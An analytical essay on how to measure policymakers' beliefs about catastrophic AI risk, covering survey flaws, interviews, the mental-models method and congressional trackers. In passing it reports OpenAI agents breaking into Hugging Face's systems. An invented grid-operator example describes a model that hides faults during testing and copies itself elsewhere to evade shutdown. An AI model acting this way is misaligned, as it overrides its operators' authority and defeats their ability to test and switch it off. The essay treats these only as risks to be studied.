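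The authors also note that the respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and attribute this to a leap in capability large enough for different groups to notice. That may be right, but people who work on AI policy are likely to read the forecasts. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two groups had reached their dates independently.

### Probabilities of losing control and of catastrophe

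The median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Answers clustered towards the two ends of that range, so few respondents gave an answer close to the median.

Respondents gave much lower estimates for catastrophe, which IST defined as AI killing more than ten million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% gave it a probability of at least 10%, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report on the web page that 40% gave at least 5%. Most gave lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%.

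Many respondents must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing ten million people, or they took the question about control to include fairly mild events. The web page describes a scenario in which humans have no way to regain control, but the findings in the full report mention only AI operating outside human control. Under the looser description, one AI agent that copied itself onto a few servers for a month would count. A respondent who had that in mind might answer 75%, while another who pictured the permanent loss of control over society might answer 15%, even if they expected the same future. The report does not reproduce the questionnaire, so readers cannot check which description respondents saw.

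The answers may also be out of date. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that the survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Respondents who put the probability at 15% in May might have answered differently in August.

### Comparing the risk with the acceptable risk

The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues got this figure by combining the answers to two questions. One asked respondents to choose a range of probabilities for ten million deaths by 2050. The other asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. On this second question, 35% chose less than 1%, 26% chose 5% or more (including 12% who chose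 20% or more), and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

The comparison between the risk and the limit includes only the 56 of the 111 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% (25 people) chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, 16% (9 people) chose the same range for both, and 39% (22 people) chose a lower range for the risk. In total, 61% (34 people) put the risk in the same range as the limit or a higher one. They make up 31% of the full sample.

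Answers are hard to interpret when a person's estimate of the risk and the risk she would accept fall in the same range. With a range of 1% to 5%, someone who thinks the risk is 1.5% and would accept 4% counts as "at" the limit, although she thinks the risk is well below it. The meaning also depends on the exact question. The authors describe the answers in the text as the risk society should accept, but in a chart caption as probabilities that would make it unacceptable to pursue AI leadership. If the question used the caption's wording, the nine people in the same range thought the risk was already unacceptable.

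The other 55 respondents might also have answered differently. Someone who refuses to put a number on acceptable risk may believe that no chance of mass death is acceptable, or that the danger is too remote to bother calculating. The 61% would have been higher with more of the first kind included and lower with more of the second.

Someone whose risk estimate is above the level they find acceptable may still not want to slow AI down. When the same survey asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. An acceptable level of risk is therefore different from a threshold for action, because someone can think the risk is too high and still expect every available remedy to make it worse.

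The questions about particular policies may be more useful to a researcher. Only 10% of respondents wanted to prioritise AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. For effectiveness against catastrophic risk, 74% rated model testing and evaluation 4 or 5 out of 5, while respondents rated international coordination lowest. They would apparently be receptive to a better test for dangerous capabilities, but a researcher proposing a treaty would first need to show them that it could work.

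### How the figures changed in the retelling

People changed the meaning of several of these results when they summarised them. On the survey's web page, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that "33% expected" AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is instead the median probability that respondents gave for this outcome, so half gave 33% or less and half gave 33% or more.

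If expecting a loss of control means giving it a probability above 50%, the published quartiles imply that between 25% and 50% of respondents expected one. At least a quarter answered 75% or more, and no more than half can have answered above the median of 33%. The exact share could be 33%, but the report does not give it.

The mistake could mislead someone choosing research. Of these practitioners, 87% gave the risk a probability of at least 10%, but a reader of the web page might think that two thirds dismiss it and need convincing that it exists. Many of the practitioners may be readier for research on how to detect or prevent a loss of control than for another argument that one could happen. Tkeshelashvili made the opposite error at the launch. The median probability was 33%, but according to Mauro, she described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control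 within ten years.

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security misreported the result on biological weapons at the same event. She said 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of such weapons being developed, and 33% thought it would within two to three years. In the full report, 33% chose "already" and 37% chose "within two to three years", for a total of 70%. She roughly doubled the share who thought AI had already increased the risk.

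She was struck by how much more the respondents agreed with one another than the biologists she talks to do. But they agree only if people who think the danger is already here are counted with those who think it is coming. The agreement is also among the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Most of them were specialists, and 33% of them is about eight people.

The authors make similar slips in the report itself. They write, once in the text and again in a chart heading, that most experts believe current risk exceeds their own threshold. Only 45% of the 56 respondents put it above their threshold, and the question was about a catastrophe by 2050. The authors also report in their discussion of the main findings that 26% of respondents thought it difficult or impossible to regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, but they don't mention that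 only the 42 people who took the cybersecurity section answered that question.

Other figures depend on how "unsure" answers are counted. The chapter reports that 74% rated model testing as effective, but the summary at its start gives 79%. Leaving out the "unsure" answers would produce a difference of about that size, though the chapter does not explain the difference. Before quoting a percentage from such a survey, readers should check the question, the number of people who answered it and how "unsure" answers were counted.

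### Whether such probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these numbers in policy even when everyone reports them correctly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of these works for human extinction by AI.

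Forecasters can estimate probabilities from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or of anything much like it. They can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so forecasters have to use personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

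A good record on other questions would not show which forecasters to trust about AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. She would greatly overstate the risk of one-in-a-million disasters. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that she was the worse forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who fear AI may be more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers it cannot justify to them.

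One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see what justifies their confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They partly answer this in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a claim about political legitimacy, and a person could accept it and still think that restrictions would lower the risk.

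Their objection is strong against anyone who treats a survey as a measurement of the danger. Shanahan and Reiner come close to doing so when they call the IST results a verdict that the national security community has "largely gotten right", although the survey could not show that the respondents were right.

But a researcher deciding what to study needs only to learn something about the respondents, and even an inaccurate belief can reveal something about the person who holds it. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes a subjective probability as a property of a person's state of knowledge rather than of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point when they write that such estimates mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". A researcher who wants to know how worried officials are therefore has a reason to ask for their estimates.

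An official's probability estimate is useful only if it reflects something stable in their thinking. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. A surveyor who took 15% as a sign of alarm would have misjudged her. It would help to ask about acceptable risk as well, and to ask the same people again a month later, since an official who says 15% in May and 2% in June has given the surveyor little useful information. The best check would be to compare the answers with later votes and decisions. IST asked each person only once, and outsiders cannot compare the answers with later decisions because IST keeps them confidential.

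### Asking for belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from a similar diagnosis but proposes asking more questions instead of ignoring the answers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, and that a single probability doesn't show how ignorant we are.

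Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die on which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has one. But you have seen a star on only one of the six faces, so your evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which he calls *belief*. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have a star, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between belief and plausibility comes from the three faces you have not seen.

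To apply this to AI, the surveyor asks a person to divide 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. In Lohn's examples, the probability is C divided by C + N, which assumes that the unknown evidence would look like the known evidence. Two officials could therefore have the same probability but quite different levels of ignorance.

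| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain it will happen (C) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Certain it will not (N) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Belief | 10% | 1% |
| Plausibility | 10% | 91% |
| Probability | 10% | 10% |

An ordinary survey would record both officials as saying 10%. Official A thinks there is already enough evidence and that it is mostly reassuring, so one more study would probably change A's estimate little. Official B thinks there is hardly any evidence, so a good study could change her estimate a lot in either direction. A researcher hoping to influence a decision would probably do better to write for B.

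A survey still has to ask for the probability separately, because people treat ignorance differently. If official B split the 0.90 she assigned to ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be 46% instead of 10%, but her belief and plausibility would be the same. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially when an analyst has combined the views of experts who disagree.

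Officials might struggle to divide 1 into three parts, given how many of IST's respondents put three dates in the wrong order. Lohn offers a version in plain words, which adds two questions to the usual one, about how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. IST's questions about dates already showed how uncertain each respondent was, but for losing control IST asked for a single number. The results therefore can't distinguish a respondent who answered 33% after years of studying the problem from one who had no idea and picked something in the middle.

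## Interviewing officials to map how they reason

An interviewer can ask the respondent who answered 33% how she chose that number, and may learn that she guessed. Interviews can also uncover different reasons for the same answer. IST's respondents rated international coordination lowest of the measures against catastrophic AI risk, but their ratings do not show why. Some may think that no inspector could find a hidden data centre, while others may doubt that the US Senate would ratify a treaty, an obstacle that better inspection technology would not remove.

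Interviewers also learn which words officials use and what officials mean by them. A procurement officer might take "loss of control" to mean that her ministry depends too heavily on one supplier. If a survey asked her about it, she would answer sincerely, but readers would mistake her answer for a view about losing control of AI.

The drawback of interviews is that they take a lot of time, so researchers interview few people. According to Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, a typical interview takes 30 to 90 minutes, and someone then has to transcribe it and sort the answers by topic. They consider interviews better suited to finding out which beliefs exist than to measuring how common each one is.

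### Sixteen people in and around government

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose jobs involved policy on AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest came from companies and civil society groups. The interviews covered risks that threaten all of humanity or a large part of it. This threshold is far above IST's ten million deaths, though Nathan and Hyams gave no number.

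The interviewers began with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then used snowball sampling, which gave them access to some very senior policymakers. This approach may also have favoured people who already took catastrophe seriously, such as an interviewee who had read theoretical work on AGI and then warned decision-makers about it. But several interviewees did not work on catastrophic risk, and they were, if anything, less optimistic about governing it. Recruitment therefore probably doesn't explain all the pessimism in the results.

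The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020, and each lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about each person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, and how well current arrangements dealt with those dangers. They also asked what hindered better arrangements and what part the public should play.

Nathan and Hyams analysed the transcripts by thematic coding. The analyst reads all the transcripts, attaches a short label (a code) to each passage that expresses an idea, and groups related codes into a few broad themes. For example, Nathan and Hyams placed a code for the idea that disasters motivate reform under a broader code, "reactiveness", which they placed under "scepticism". They used a version called reflexive thematic analysis, in which the analyst keeps revising the codes while reading and so can add codes for unexpected ideas.

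The results depend heavily on the analyst. Another pair of researchers might have sorted the same transcripts into different themes, and the paper reports no independent second coding. The questions also affect the results, since asking 16 people how well current governance works is likely to produce a theme on that subject.

### The four themes

Nathan and Hyams called their first theme "scepticism". Interviewees in different governments and fields thought existing policies were inadequate for a catastrophe. One who had written AI policy was unsure what would happen in a large international crisis involving AI. Several expected governments to improve their defences only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a government adviser pointed out that the United States had rethought homeland security only after the attacks of September 2001, and feared that the world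 would treat pandemics the same way.

When the interviewer asked about future dangers, some interviewees soon turned to what they could do now by extending existing practice. Nathan and Hyams call this habit the "problem-solving mindset". A report with forty pages on how AI might end in disaster and one paragraph on what to do about it is probably poorly balanced for such officials.

The theme of "realism" covers what interviewees said about power and incentives. A health security specialist expected any government to serve its own citizens first, whatever agreements it had signed. Another interviewee described international civil servants as occupied with their mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies' budgets. Yet the interviewees resisted explaining everything by power. One former government researcher blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.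 Several also distrusted grand plans. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms, and this is a reason to bring officials a specific proposal.

Nathan and Hyams used the label "influence" for remarks about what one person can achieve, often by choosing the right words. One interviewee explained that a health ministry asking the treasury for money for "preparedness" will have to say what that means and what the return on the investment is, and that budget officials have no standard definition. Another thought that people who learn the language of a new issue early can shape how others later discuss it, but can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened.

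For example, a man who worked to influence legislators described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of the problem deserved more attention. He helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money then went to research on the ethics of the issue. He said the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it. A survey of members would have recorded that indifference but not shown that the money was available, because the aide's beliefs were the ones that mattered for this decision.

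The last theme, "governance outside government", covers hopes for codes of conduct, technical standards, research funders and investors. One interviewee thought the real decisions had probably come from the private sector and financial institutions. A biotechnology expert was most optimistic about new bodies that would connect scientists with regulators.

Scientists may not be ready to take on this work. Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 AI and biotechnology researchers for a companion study, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that colleagues building AGI know somebody will have to create institutions to control it, but think "it's somebody else's job". If both sets of interviews are typical, some officials and scientists are each relying on the other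 group to act. Separate polls of the two groups could easily miss this, because respondents in both might simply express strong support for better governance.

### The label "global catastrophic risk"

Interviewees disagreed about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One said it scares senior leaders and that officials who work on reducing risk would consider it "too far out". This person suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to terms those officials already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general about working on catastrophic and existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

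Nathan and Hyams conclude that familiar policy language is more likely to persuade policymakers, while the catastrophic label may help raise public awareness. The advice is plausible, but it rests on a handful of opinions about how other people react. Researchers could test it cheaply in a randomised trial by sending officials the same briefing under one of two titles and counting how many in each group ask for a meeting.

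The label has become more respectable since then. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published an analysis for the US Department of Homeland Security under a task order named "Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment". By 2026, retired generals were giving IST their estimates of the probability that AI would kill ten million people. An official who uses the phrase now probably risks less embarrassment than in 2020, though none of this shows that the phrase persuades anyone.

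### Obstacles at three levels

Nathan and Hyams sorted what they heard into three levels taken from a study of why senior decision-makers do not do more about climate change.

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | No new ones | Individual action; helping non-governmental organisations |
| Organisational | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; neglect of the topic | Policy language; reform momentum; institutional reform |
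| Societal | Economic competition; strategic competition | None |

Language and momentum are on both sides because they can help or hinder. An unfamiliar term keeps a risk off the agenda, but a familiar one can get it on. Likewise, a reform is hard to start without staff and a budget but hard to stop once it has them. Nathan and Hyams put institutional reform in brackets because interviewees did not naturally bring up ideas such as a commissioner for future generations.

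The lack of individual obstacles is weak evidence that there are none, because the interviewees were describing their own profession and few people volunteer that they are the problem. In the survey of American local officials, by contrast, 52% said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. The cell for societal opportunities is empty because Nathan and Hyams reasoned that any change would have to start with a person or an institution, so they counted it at one of the other levels. The empty cell doesn't mean that interviewees thought competition between states was impossible to reduce.

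They suggest that future studies build on climate policy research, where the open question is why officials who accept a risk still do not act decisively. They could not answer that question for AI from their own interviews, which did not establish how likely each interviewee thought a catastrophe was.

### What the interviews can support now

Sixteen interviews can show that some policymakers hold a belief, but not that most officials do, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim otherwise. The interviews also can't show that a belief is absent. A random sample of 16 would miss a view held by one official in ten 19% of the time, and a view held by one in twenty 44% of the time. A sample recruited by referral could miss such views more often.

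Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin report that 10 to 15 interviews are typically enough, because later ones add few new ideas, but their advice is for a single audience facing a particular decision. Nathan and Hyams interviewed campaigners and people from several governments and companies about two technologies. They do not say how many interviewees worked on AI, and much of what they quote concerns pandemics. About a third of the remarks they attribute to a numbered interviewee come from two people with United Nations experience.

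Every interview also took place at least two years before the release of ChatGPT. Interviewees' remarks about elections, budgets and competition between states probably still hold, since none of these depends on what AI can do, but their remarks about AI as a distant or embarrassing subject are out of date. Shaping the debate through language may also be harder now that more governments have taken positions, as the US Department of War has. The study is still useful for writing survey questions. For example, a surveyor could ask officials today whether they lack the time, authority or vocabulary to deal with catastrophic risk, to find out how common each complaint is.

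### The mental-models method

Thematic coding organises what officials say, but to separate their mistakes from their insights, a researcher needs something to compare their beliefs with. *Risk Communication* (2001), by M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, describes a way to make this comparison using mental models. A mental model is a person's own picture of how something works, such as how radon gets into a house and what would remove it.

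In the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, they complain that people who write about risks usually ask technical experts what the audience should hear, without checking what the audience already believes. Their method has four main steps before anyone writes a briefing:

1. Draw the experts' diagram. The team reads the scientific literature, consults specialists, and draws an influence diagram, in which arrows connect the factors that affect the outcome. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing about the first should change one's prediction of the second.
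2. Interview the audience. The interviewer starts with a very general request, such as "Tell me all about the issue of climate change", and becomes more specific later. The diagram determines which topics to cover, but the interviewer avoids introducing the experts' terms and does not correct mistakes.
3. Compare the two. The team marks links that interviewees left out and links that they got wrong, along with anything they mentioned that the experts had overlooked.
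4. Survey a larger sample, using the interviewees' own wording, to estimate how common each belief is.

The team then drafts a briefing about the gaps that matter most, and tests it on members of the audience.

The interviews come before the survey because surveyors can only ask about mistakes they have thought of. When Bostrom and colleagues interviewed people about climate change in the early 1990s, they found that some thought any environmentally friendly behaviour, such as recycling, would help prevent it. Read, Bostrom and colleagues based a questionnaire on interviews like these (*What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, 1994). According to Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, the answers showed the same confusion in a larger sample, and the surveyors would probably not have asked about it without the interviews.

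A 1992 survey in Pittsburgh found that educated people often confused climate change with the depletion of the ozone layer, as Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) recall in *Now what do people know about global climate change?*. Someone who confused the two could be very worried about climate change and respond by giving up aerosol sprays. Asking how worried she was would not have revealed her confusion.

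Interviews sometimes reveal that the experts are missing something. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give an example in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Farmers in Kenya had rejected dipping poultry carcasses in disinfectant, which could have reduced foodborne illness. The experts learned from interviews that consumers did not want to buy the treated meat because they feared the chemicals. Explaining the health benefits to the farmers again would not have solved this. In such cases, Morgan and Fischhoff recommend adding the missing factor to the experts' diagram and, if necessary, bringing in someone who understands it.

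### An invented example: losing control of AI on a power grid

Suppose a team wants to inform officials at an energy ministry who decide whether grid operators may use AI agents. Everything in this example is invented, including the quotations.

The team's experts draw a simple diagram of how operators could lose control of an AI model. In it, competition between AI companies shortens testing, so faults in a model's goals go undetected. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also hide these faults. Once in use, a faulty model acts against its operators, who lose control if they do not switch it off. They may be unable to because the model has copied itself elsewhere, or unwilling to because the power grid depends on it.

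The team then asks twelve officials to explain, in their own words, how people might lose control of an AI system.

| What officials said | Comparison with the experts' diagram | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "It has to pass the safety tests first." Nobody mentioned that a model might behave better in a test. | A missing link that the experts can already demonstrate | Explanation, with a demonstration |
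| "We'd pull the plug." They imagined one machine in one building. | A mistaken link | Explanation of how a model can run in many data centres at once |
| "How long would the lights be out if we switched it off?" | A link that the experts drew but have never measured | New research, such as shutdown drills with grid operators |
| "I'm not sure I'm allowed to order a shutdown." | A factor missing from the experts' diagram | New legal research, and a new box in the diagram |

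The team can choose between explanation and research by checking whether any expert could answer the official today. An engineer could explain in ten minutes why there is no single plug to pull. But nobody could say how long the power would be out, so that question needs research, because even a clearer briefing would still be a guess.

Next, the team surveys 300 officials and finds that 70% believe an operator could simply pull the plug, while 20% doubt that they have the authority to order a shutdown. Although the belief about the plug is more common, resolving the legal question may matter more if the 20% includes the few people who would have to give the order.

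### Applying the method to officials and AI

No published study appears to have used the mental-models method to study officials' beliefs about AI. In *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014) adapted the method to emerging technologies, but their aim was to inform the public's decisions. In *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, Ho and Goh (2025) studied how the public and developers in Singapore think about AI in autonomous vehicles. Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared different groups' mental models of AI, according to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. Vael Gates conducted around 100 structured interviews with AI experts about AI risk.

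Researchers have already used the method on a global danger. *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction* combined expert interviews and focus groups with a survey of 739 British adults about the loss of species. The experts' diagram would be harder to draw for AI, because AI experts disagree about much of what belongs in it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. A team that consulted only safety researchers would therefore draw more routes to disaster than one that consulted the whole field, and would count more of the officials' beliefs as mistakes.

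Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend including experts with opposing views when a subject is contested. A team studying AI could go further and mark each arrow as agreed or disputed. An official who leaves out a disputed arrow has taken a side, perhaps without knowing it, and a fair briefing would include an explanation of the disagreement.

Officials' time need not be the main obstacle. Fifteen interviews of 30 to 90 minutes would take 8 to 23 hours of their time in total, compared with 56 to 93 hours for the IST survey.

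## Inferring beliefs from public statements

Researchers can infer what members of Congress believe about AI from their public statements. All members speak in public, so this method can include the many who will never give a researcher half an hour. It is also inexpensive, as *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) covered every sitting member for about $300, which is what IST paid two of its respondents. The method's weakness is that politicians choose their public words for effect.

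### From a speech to a grade

The researcher collects statements, writes a rubric that defines which statements earn which grade, grades each person, and checks the grades. Errors can occur at every step.

Collecting public statements favours people who talk a lot. Roe used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search the web for each member's remarks on AI, and found nothing substantial for 151 of them. Roe left them out, which is better than counting them as unconcerned, but some of them may be worried and silent. The words a researcher collects also may not be the member's own. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found that legislators use substantial AI assistance in writing their speeches, though he found no effect on their policy positions. A member who delivers such a speech has still accepted its position, but she may not have chosen the word "existential" over "serious", so a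 rubric shouldn't depend on single words.

Writing the rubric is hard because politicians mix worries about AI with worries about China. At a hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, then warned that China was pushing to dominate AGI. At the same hearing, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, he said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until we know it is safe. These statements could reflect fear of AI, of China or of both. Roe scored the two concerns separately. The existential risk instructions reserved the top score for politicians who think AI endangers humanity and not just the United States. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in a member's views on AI, 50 that it was one motive among several, and 100 that it was the only motive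 and that the member also called an AI race a serious concern. A member who met only one of the two conditions for 100 had no obvious score.

Roe then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, do the scoring. Such models give different scores on different attempts, so Roe averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability. If the model had a 60% chance of answering 90 and a 40% chance of answering 30, the member got 66. Averaging reduces the noise, but a 66 could mean either that a member is moderately concerned or that her statements have two very different readings.

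Checking a language model's classifications matters most when few people hold the belief. Suppose 30 of the 535 members of Congress have made alarmed statements, and the model classifies 95% of members correctly, whether they are alarmed or not. It would find 28 or 29 of the 30 but wrongly list about 25 of the other 505, so nearly half the names on its list would be mistakes. Someone who checked only the listed names could remove the mistakes but would not find the one or two alarmed members the model missed.

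Checkers should also grade a random sample before they see the model's grades, because it is easy to accept a grade that is already there. Simple agreement between two graders can overstate how well they agree, because some of it happens by chance. If each gives 30% of members a high grade, they will agree on 58% of members by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Roe reports only spot checks, in which the scores looked reasonable and the quotations contained at least one minor mistake.

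Another way to check the grades is to ask the people who were graded. In June 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of Congress by hand as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed, and emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. She recounts in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* that ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Representative Dave Min had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians didn't deal with AI. After her email he sent a statement that also described AI innovation as exciting, and she moved him from "critical" to "mixed".

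About a dozen Democrats left the critical group in this way. Nearly 60% of the 134 Democrats remained in it, so the figure would have been close to 70% without the emails. Some of the changes probably corrected mistakes, but an office that knows its answer will go into a public database also has a reason to soften it. The check moved the results mostly in one direction, since only one Republican office asked for a change and only one Democrat objected to being called positive.

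### The trackers of Congress

Roe found that roughly 20 members were "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter a great deal, and the post names 21. According to Roe's notes, seven of the 21 showed little or no concern for safety, usually because they cared about beating China. Representative Nancy Mace, for example, said that all other risks would seem tame if America fell behind. That leaves at most 14 who took both AGI and its dangers seriously.

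Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, announced a successor, airiskrecord.org, on 19 November. It covers the next Congress, elected that month. Claude collected members' statements and gave each member a letter grade. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly. He counts an A or a B as taking catastrophic risk seriously, and 42 senators and 120 representatives meet that standard. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", gets a strong A, while Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gets a B.

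Amram describes the same 42 senators as taking "the existential stakes seriously", which doesn't follow. A senator who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen takes a catastrophic risk seriously but may never have considered extinction. The House figure is less reliable than the Senate one because it depends more on unchecked grades.

Another tracker, DConAI, covers a wider range of topics and charts how support changes over time. Amram thinks its grades have had less human review than those in his own tracker, and he has proposed merging the two.

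| Count | Date | What it counts | Human checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January 2026 | Members convinced that AGI matters | Spot checks | About 20 |
| AI Policy Network | Mid-2026 | Members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | Not stated | 39 or 40 |
| NOTUS | June 2026 | General attitude to AI | Graded by hand; every member asked | 256 sorted |
| Amram | November 2026 | Members of the next Congress who take catastrophic risk seriously | Nearly all senators; fewer representatives | 42 senators, 120 representatives |

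The AI Policy Network's figures come second-hand from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA. The essay gives 40 in the text and 39 in a later comment.

The counts differ on whether AI divides the parties. The 39 members were almost evenly divided, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Roe also found no obvious party split on AGI, although most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. Mathur, however, found that nearly 70% of Republicans were positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. These results are compatible because a member can want data centres built quickly and still fear losing control of the AI that runs in them. Mathur's figures would therefore mislead someone looking for Republican support for a rule on loss of control.

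### From 40 members to 162

Amram's total of 162 is about four times the mid-2026 count, but the two rubrics measure different things. The earlier count would include a member who spoke about AGI only as something to achieve before China does, but Amram's probably would not. A member who warned of AI-assisted bioweapons without mentioning AGI could get a B from Amram but would not appear in the earlier count. Amram also collected posts from X, and may have found statements there that other searches missed.

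Elections explain only part of the difference. About a third of Senate seats were up for election in November. Even if 15 new senators had all earned an A or a B, 27 of Amram's 42 would still have served in the previous Senate. Turnover could matter more in the House, where every seat was up.

Some growth was also likely without any special event. The CeSIA essay says the number of members discussing AGI or loss of control doubles about every 5.5 months, which would raise it from 39 to about 73 by mid-November. That rate doesn't fit the essay's claim that the number was "a handful" in early 2023. If "a handful" means five, the number took three and a half years to reach 39, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace, it would reach about 50 by mid-November.

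A count of the members of Congress who have ever expressed a given view can fall only when some of them leave Congress. A member who warned about loss of control in 2024 and has since lost interest is still counted in 2026.

The rise from 40 to 162 therefore doesn't measure how many members changed their position. Measuring that would require applying one rubric to the same members' dated statements, for instance from the three months before and after 8 September 2026, a date that matters because of what happened in Congress that week.

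### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction* (2026).

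Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new federal regulator, and Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. By Friday, Speaker Mike Johnson had received a letter urging him to cancel the House's recess (Solender, *Scoop: Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*).

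The people with the most control over legislation moved least. President Trump said he had no such concerns, and Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad bill. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that on 13 September Johnson said Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building AI.

Senator Ted Cruz would be hard for any tracker to grade. He chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that he called the subject "scary stuff" in a television interview and hoped to make progress on a bill about catastrophic risks. He also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that give to liberal causes. His grade might range from a B to a fail, depending on whether the grader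 saw only the interview or only the posts.

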